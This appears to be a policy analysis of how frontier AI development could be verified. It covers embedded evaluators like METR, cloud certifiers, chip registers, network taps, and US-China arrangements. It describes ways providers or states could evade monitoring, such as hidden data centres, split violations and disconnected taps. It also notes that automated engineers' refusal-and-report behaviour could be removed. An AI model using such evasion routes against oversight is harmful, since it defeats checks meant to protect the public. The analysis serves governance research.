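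In November, Amodei (2026) proposed making such evaluators part of the law. The legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

An embedded evaluator could be quite useful for enforcing such a wait, because someone inside the company can read the job schedule and question the engineers, whereas a network tap at the edge of a data centre reveals little about training. But the company writes the schedule, so the evaluator would still need a way to find work missing from it.

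#### Too few, too close and easy to dismiss

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

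Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar point about staff numbers in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of experience. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

These objections seem right about authority, and they are hard to answer while access depends on the company's goodwill. The team's small size limits some tasks more than others. Six people could each read 500 random records, which is enough to detect a fairly common practice but not to find one hidden incident.

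#### Is the plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. Regulation is captured when it comes to serve the industry it should restrain, for example through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Sacks had already questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

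Some evidence supports the charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, since it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A leaked bill that the company drafted would have overridden much state law, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no law at all. But thezvi reports, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the November proposal opposes overriding state law broadly.

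The objection is much stronger against a company writing its own law than against the use of evaluators. An evaluator inside Anthropic constrains Anthropic before anyone else. The obvious remedy for the risk that companies will capture their evaluators is to have a public body appoint and pay the evaluators, which the White House accord does not do.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims about risk, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Recomputation tests a claim with a definite answer, such as whether an output came from the approved model, whereas a claim that the risk is low depends on judgement. Embedded evaluators could reach firmer conclusions if companies also had to make claims of the first kind.

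### Cloud companies as certifiers

Many providers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already count machines and hours for billing. A cloud company can also measure the electricity the machines use, and because it runs the network, it can see how much data leaves, when, and to which addresses. It could confirm the size of a rented cluster, or notice that thousands of chips had been busy for months.

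A cloud company usually can't tell which model a customer ran, because customers often encrypt their data or process it in trusted execution environments. Still, it would make a convenient network certifier, since it controls the cables where the taps would go. The verifier could also check the provider's manifest against the cloud company's bills. If the company charged for 50,000 chips and the manifest accounted for the work of only 40,000, the verifier could ask about the other 10,000.

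Cloud companies could lose money by reporting a provider's violations. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a provider worth $500 billion. If it reported a violation that reduced the provider's value by 5%, it would lose $2.5 billion on its shares, and perhaps a large customer as well. A fee for keeping honest records would hardly make up for that. Google also develops competing models, so it might be tempted to look too closely at Anthropic's traffic.

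When a provider owns its data centre, as xAI does with Colossus 1, there is no separate cloud company to ask. Asking the cloud company also fails between rival states if each government colludes with its own companies, as Cankaya assumes. For domestic rules, a sensible compromise would be for the cloud company to house a recording device that belongs to the regulator. The cloud company would supply bills and cable plans but would not keep the only record.

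### What an independent checker needs

These cases suggest six requirements. The first is a record-keeper that is neither the provider nor the judge. A judge who also keeps the record can conceal its own mistakes. The regulators and METR are separate from the companies they judge, but they depend on records those companies keep. The missing transcripts show that such records can have gaps even when a company is looking for its own failures.

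The provider should not control the checker's pay either. El Destape reports that METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and that it raised $71 million in six months from other donors. But METR relies on the companies for access to their models and for free use of them in its tests. A company that can end this access has much the same power over an evaluator as one that pays its fees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A legislature could go further by charging all providers a levy, having a public body assign the evaluators, and making access a legal duty.

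Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from growing too close to the people they check, but at present there are few evaluators to rotate. METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite its funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The same staff could move between companies, and METR has already assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, staff would take what they learned at one company to its competitors, so the companies would probably insist on a waiting period, which would make the shortage worse.

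Liability would penalize a checker for approving a provider carelessly or leaking its secrets. Fines could work for a large audit firm, but a non-profit could never compensate a company for the theft of a frontier model. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a system METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. For a small evaluator, liability probably requires insurance or a government guarantee. Its inability to cover the loss of a stolen model is also a reason not to give it the weights.

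Customers' privacy limits what any human checker should read. Anthropic withholds customer data from METR to protect that privacy, so METR can't judge how customers use the models. Hashes and a sealed evaluation environment would let machines screen the data without showing it to the evaluators.

Finally, the checker must be free to publish bad results. If a provider can suppress them, a favourable review means little, because readers don't know how many unfavourable ones the provider has withheld. Anthropic held a veto over publication in October but did not use it. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A simple safeguard would be to announce every review before it starts, with a publication date, so that readers would notice a missing report.

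| Checker | Separate record-keeper? | Pay outside the provider's control? | Customers' data | Bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No | Yes | Officials must keep it confidential | The Commission decides what to publish |
| Auditor under the White House accord | No | No guarantee | Not addressed | Go to the company's board |
| Chinese regulators | No | Yes | Officials must keep it confidential | The regulators decide what to publish |
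| METR inside Anthropic | No | Yes, but its access is voluntary | Off limits | METR publishes them, with redactions |
| Cloud company | Yes, if the provider is only a customer | No | Often encrypted | No duty to publish unless a law creates one |

The European Commission could meet most of these requirements with the fewest changes, because it already appoints and pays its experts and can punish a refusal to cooperate. It would mainly need a duty to publish failures and a rule requiring providers to accept an independent recorder.

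## Setting up verification between the United States and China

No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so any verification between them would depend on an agreement. So far, the two governments have agreed to little beyond further talks.

### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Within days, during Xi's state visit to the White House, the two governments announced further rounds and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super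 intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both governments expected the next round in November.

The White House summary does not define "incident", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. The two would then need a common threshold for passing reports on, and probably some technical staff. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

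A channel like this carries only what a government chooses to send, and it may fail in a crisis. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military action on its own. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's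 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

This promise would be unusually hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes fairly good prospects for verification at data centres but severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. A rerun could show that a model had recommended a strike, but not whether the officer who approved it had time to disagree. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes the same kind of flaw in the two countries' 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets online with the intent of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the pledge did not last.

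### Three ways to divide the work

The two governments could check each other directly, give the work to an international agency, or each have a national body check at home and exchange evidence. The table shows who would do what if verification used hashed traffic records, random samples and recomputation.

| Question | Direct checks | International agency | National bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the traffic record? | The rival state holds the hashes, the provider the data | The agency holds the hashes, the provider the data | The provider's own government holds the hashes |
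| Who draws the samples? | The rival state, at random, with a small quota of targeted challenges | The agency | The provider's own government |
| Where does recomputation happen? | In a sealed room at the provider's data centre, on machines from both sides | In a facility that the agency runs or supervises | In a domestic laboratory |
| Who can block a finding? | The provider can withhold a verdict, but the rival can treat that as a failure | A majority of the agency's governing board | The provider's own government |

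#### Direct checks

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to February 2026, is a good test case for direct checking. The two sides exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspecting side named the site only after its team had arrived in the country, which served the same purpose as an unpredictable sample. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A joint commission discussed disputes but could act only by agreement. Each side could draw its own conclusions, though it could not force the other to accept them.

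Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A missile that inspectors miss one year will probably still exist the next, but a computation leaves no trace unless someone records it. If a government disconnected the network taps during a dispute, its rival would notice at once that the hashes had stopped, but no later inspection could establish what had been computed in the meantime.

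Direct checking requires little from outsiders, but the two governments would have to make a major concession by letting each other's equipment into their most valuable data centres.

#### An international agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often propose as a model for AI, has its weakest mandate in the United States and China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under the agency's inspection. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. Within those limits, the system works in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the agency's inspectors work there alongside two national nuclear bodies, and presents this as a useful precedent for AI.

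The agency's governing board has 35 member states and decides most questions by majority, so a single state cannot block a finding. But as Baker and colleagues explain, the agency leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The agency has also often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI agency would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, and each country would have reason to report only the other's violations.

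Politics makes this form unlikely for now. Xi has called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, which campaigns for such agreements. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, ruled out anything similar after the September summit, and Stan quotes him as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

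An agency could still do a smaller job, such as storing a second copy of the hashes to prevent disputes over whose copy is genuine.

#### National bodies that exchange evidence

The incident channel fits the third form, because each government would collect reports at home and decide what to pass on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of this kind on new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, and unofficial meetings between experts on less sensitive subjects. The think tank IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and it wants national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for them.

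National bodies are the easiest to set up, because no foreigner has to enter a data centre, but they provide the weakest evidence. If a government colludes with its own companies, as Cankaya assumes, the parties under suspicion keep the records, choose the samples and judge the results. Even an honest national body would have trouble proving its honesty. *Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law, and the American accord of September 2026 lets companies choose their own auditors.

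This form would be much stronger if the national body sent its hashes abroad as the traffic passed, so that it couldn't rewrite the record later, and if the other government then chose some of the samples. The national body would control the taps, so it could still leave traffic out, and it could misreport the recomputation. But it would have to decide what to conceal before it knew which records the other side would ask about.

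The United States and China could start with national bodies and move towards direct checks in stages. They could first compare methods on public models, then exchange hashes from a few data centres, and admit each other's equipment only after it had survived serious attempts to break it. If they started with an international agency, they would have to settle the hardest political question before anyone had tested the equipment.

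### Research that both sides could trust

All three forms need equipment that both sides accept. Chinese and Western researchers addressed this in a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between scientists from both sides. They draw lessons from past cooperation and examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat them as complementary.

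Most methods in this field fall under oversight, such as inspectors and embedded evaluators, proof-based methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, or infrastructure, such as network taps and sealed rooms. They complement one another because a tap or an inspector might reveal a computation that the provider never offered to prove.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and companies.

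The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent for joint development. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists watched a nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site and measured its force with instruments they had designed together. Mayhew (2021), in *Back to the Future*, describes this Joint Verification Experiment as a success and as the start of official cooperation on verification between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. The experiment supported a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which leaders had signed 14 years earlier, in 1974. An AI agreement could not wait that long, which is a good reason to begin the research before the negotiations.

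Verification is also one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared research fields by the risk that cooperation would advance harmful capabilities, expose secrets or give a partner opportunities to do damage, and found verification mechanisms suitable for cooperation. A network tap does not make anyone's model more capable, although a partner who helps design the tap could learn its weaknesses.

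To reduce that danger, Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. Sabotaging the design would be risky, because a flaw planted by one side would weaken its own monitoring too. The country hosting the devices would oversee their manufacture and assembly, scan them for additions and take apart a random sample.

Interest in such tools extends beyond the West. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and against leaving those records with the developer alone. This is an academic's opinion, not Chinese policy, but the proposed records are nearly the same as those Western designs would produce.

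A first joint experiment would not require either country to share secrets. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and Cankaya has already replayed one, Qwen3-4B, on American chips. The two countries could run a public model in a small monitored cluster, let each country's team try to hide a forbidden job from the other, and publish what the monitoring equipment missed.

### Six layers of evidence

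Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle check the whole agreement, which means both monitoring the work at known data centres and searching for secret ones.

| Layer | At a declared data centre | Against a hidden data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign statements about what they computed | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | A state may break them, and the rival may distrust their maker |
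| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts compare the total work done with the work declared | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrapyard | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations | Builders and suppliers report secret sites | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
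| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | The same | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | The same | The evidence is hard to show to others |

Some layers could start much sooner than others. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

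The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet verifiers regularly in person, and collect a reward for exposing a lie. Many people could expose one. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254, not including the people who build and maintain the data centres.

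That advantage may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require automated engineers to refuse forbidden tasks and report them, but acknowledge that someone could remove this behaviour. Neither China nor the United States seems likely, also, to let the other's officials meet its engineers in private. Interviews limited to a short list of agreed questions seem more realistic.

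### Why the search must include undeclared data centres

If checks at declared data centres caught 95% of violations but the search for hidden data centres found only 10% of them, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one. Its risk of getting caught would be 10%, far below the 32% needed to deter cheating in Gan's illustrative model, and better network taps would not raise that risk.

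Several weak methods can help if they fail for different reasons. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each independently had a 15% chance of exposing the hidden site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. But a government could defeat all three by employing a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely, so the combined chance may be much closer to 15%.

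Tracking the chips is more promising, because every large data centre needs thousands of them. Inspectors would keep a register of where each chip is and who owns it, draw serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If someone had diverted 10,000 of 4 million registered chips to a secret site, about 1,200 checks would give a 95% chance of drawing at least one chip that its owner could not show them, and about 150 would give a 32% chance.

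With this method, each half of the verification also helps check the other. Inspectors can use the register to see how many chips should be at each declared data centre, and the chips they count there account for most of the register. Suppose factory records show a million chips, and inspectors find 900,000 in declared data centres and 60,000 in warehouses or scrapyards. The 40,000 still missing would be enough for several secret clusters.

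The register has to be complete, however, because a sample can't include chips that were never registered. Companies have already sold millions of chips without a register in place. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a US government investigation into possible chip smuggling, and smugglers would be unlikely to register their chips. New factories could be the largest gap. Inspectors would need access to chip plants in both China and Taiwan, and each government would have to trust the production figures.

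Satellites and inspections of suspicious sites could help, but Baker and colleagues class them as supplementary because a determined state could evade them, for example by building data centres under water. Developers can also spread one training run across many small sites. However, anyone building a hidden site still has to obtain equipment, and so few companies can build an underwater data centre that an intelligence service could watch them.

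A government could also split a violation evenly between a declared site and a hidden one so that each half stays below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each search at half the limit for the whole agreement.

Scher and Thiergart hope that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, which is more plausible for some questions than for others. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work lists what a verifier needs to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Physical access helps most with locating the chips, because an inspector can count racks without new technology but cannot see what they are computing. Inspections are therefore a better substitute for a chip register than for a network tap.

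### What the pilots have shown

Amodo Design, the engineering firm that developed the memory wipe, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let the two countries slow AI development "without having to naively trust one another". Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its memory-wipe tests support a much narrower claim about what a single machine holds.

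Lucid Computing, another builder with a stake in the results, plans a European testbed that it will let outsiders attack. That makes the pilot more informative than a demonstration by the company itself, but the testbed will have only 16 chips, and an agreement would cover thousands.

Cankaya's exact reruns are the strongest results on real hardware. Other researchers with the same chips can repeat them, so they don't depend on anyone's good faith. Neither the recorder designed for rival states nor the sealed room has been built yet.

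No pilot has tested the whole process, from recording a packet to reaching a verdict, against a skilled opponent trying to cheat. Until one does, a government relying on this verification would have little basis for estimating the chance of detecting cheating.

### What the two sides would dispute

#### Military sites and spying

If an agreement exempted military data centres, each side would be tempted to move forbidden work into them. Yet governments have often accepted such exemptions to reach agreement. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban negotiations failed to produce a complete ban, and the final treaty did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

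As a compromise, each side could keep a small number of chips at closed sites. Inspectors would stay out of those sites, count the chips elsewhere and compare the total with the register. The allowance would have to be too small for a frontier training run, so this would protect ordinary military uses of AI but not a military programme to build the most advanced models. Each government might also worry that a register would give its rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that, despite that risk, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

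Suspicion of espionage is already high. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Because distillation requires only answers, the recorded traffic would be worth stealing even if the weights were safe.

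An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up their secrets. That may be true of the computation itself, but secrets could still leak through an inspector who notices how a company has laid out its data centre, or through a device with a hidden transmitter. Nuclear inspectors face similar suspicions, and their hosts accompany them throughout a visit.

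#### Unequal numbers of chips

Any limit on computing would treat the two countries unequally. If the United States had 10 million advanced chips and China had 2 million, a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Under an equal cap of 2 million, the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its chips, while China would give up none. Even under a limit on the size of a single training run, which sounds fairer, the United States could still run five times as many experiments below the limit.

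China has objected to measures that would stop it from catching up, and Kimmel expects it to see many proposals as disguised attempts to contain its rise. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, which Kimmel considers the closest parallel to AI. The United States, in turn, worries about losing its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (4 December 2026), Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely, and getting no clear answer.

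Equal inspection quotas would expose a larger share of sites in the country with fewer data centres. If each side could make 20 visits a year, and one country had 200 large data centres and the other 50, inspectors could visit at most 10% of the first country's sites and 40% of the second's. Quotas proportional to the number of sites would be fairer, but they would reward a government for declaring fewer sites, which is another reason to track chips.

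#### Chips that only one side has

Cankaya tested exact replay only on Nvidia chips, but China may soon do much of its work on other chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own. Until someone shows that Chinese chips give repeatable results, a Chinese provider could blame a failed check on differences in rounding. The United States has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Google uses chips of its own design.

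American export controls further complicate verification. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, and its results match those of the older H100, so China could study the chips behind some American services, but not the newer Blackwell generation. A sealed room in an American data centre would need such chips in the machine that China relies on. In Cankaya's design, China would not need to trust the fast chips, so an American supplier could provide them and they would never have to leave the United States. But Chinese officials would still be operating advanced American chips, and on 16 November Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to them, including through remote rental, so verification would probably need an explicit exemption.

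#### Who may change the rules

Technical limits go out of date. If the computing needed for the same training halved each year, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow eight times as much effective training by the end. Baker and colleagues therefore want governments to review their thresholds regularly. They also warn that a limit on computing may not capture the danger it is meant to prevent.

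A body that can update a limit can also tighten it. Kratsios's statement suggests that the Trump administration would not give an international body that power, and the Korea Times article describes Beijing as convinced that whoever writes the rules gains leverage. Under a two-member council like the one in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), either government could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to discuss it.

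The two countries could instead agree in advance on a schedule that lowers the limit each year unless both vote to keep it. The side that wants looser rules would then no longer benefit from refusing to negotiate, although it could still withdraw from the agreement. To speed up changes to equipment, engineers from both sides might approve a new tap or a software update by themselves, as long as it did not alter what the agreement permits. The agreement would need to define carefully which changes engineers can approve, because a more sensitive tap can expose activity that a government had assumed would stay private.
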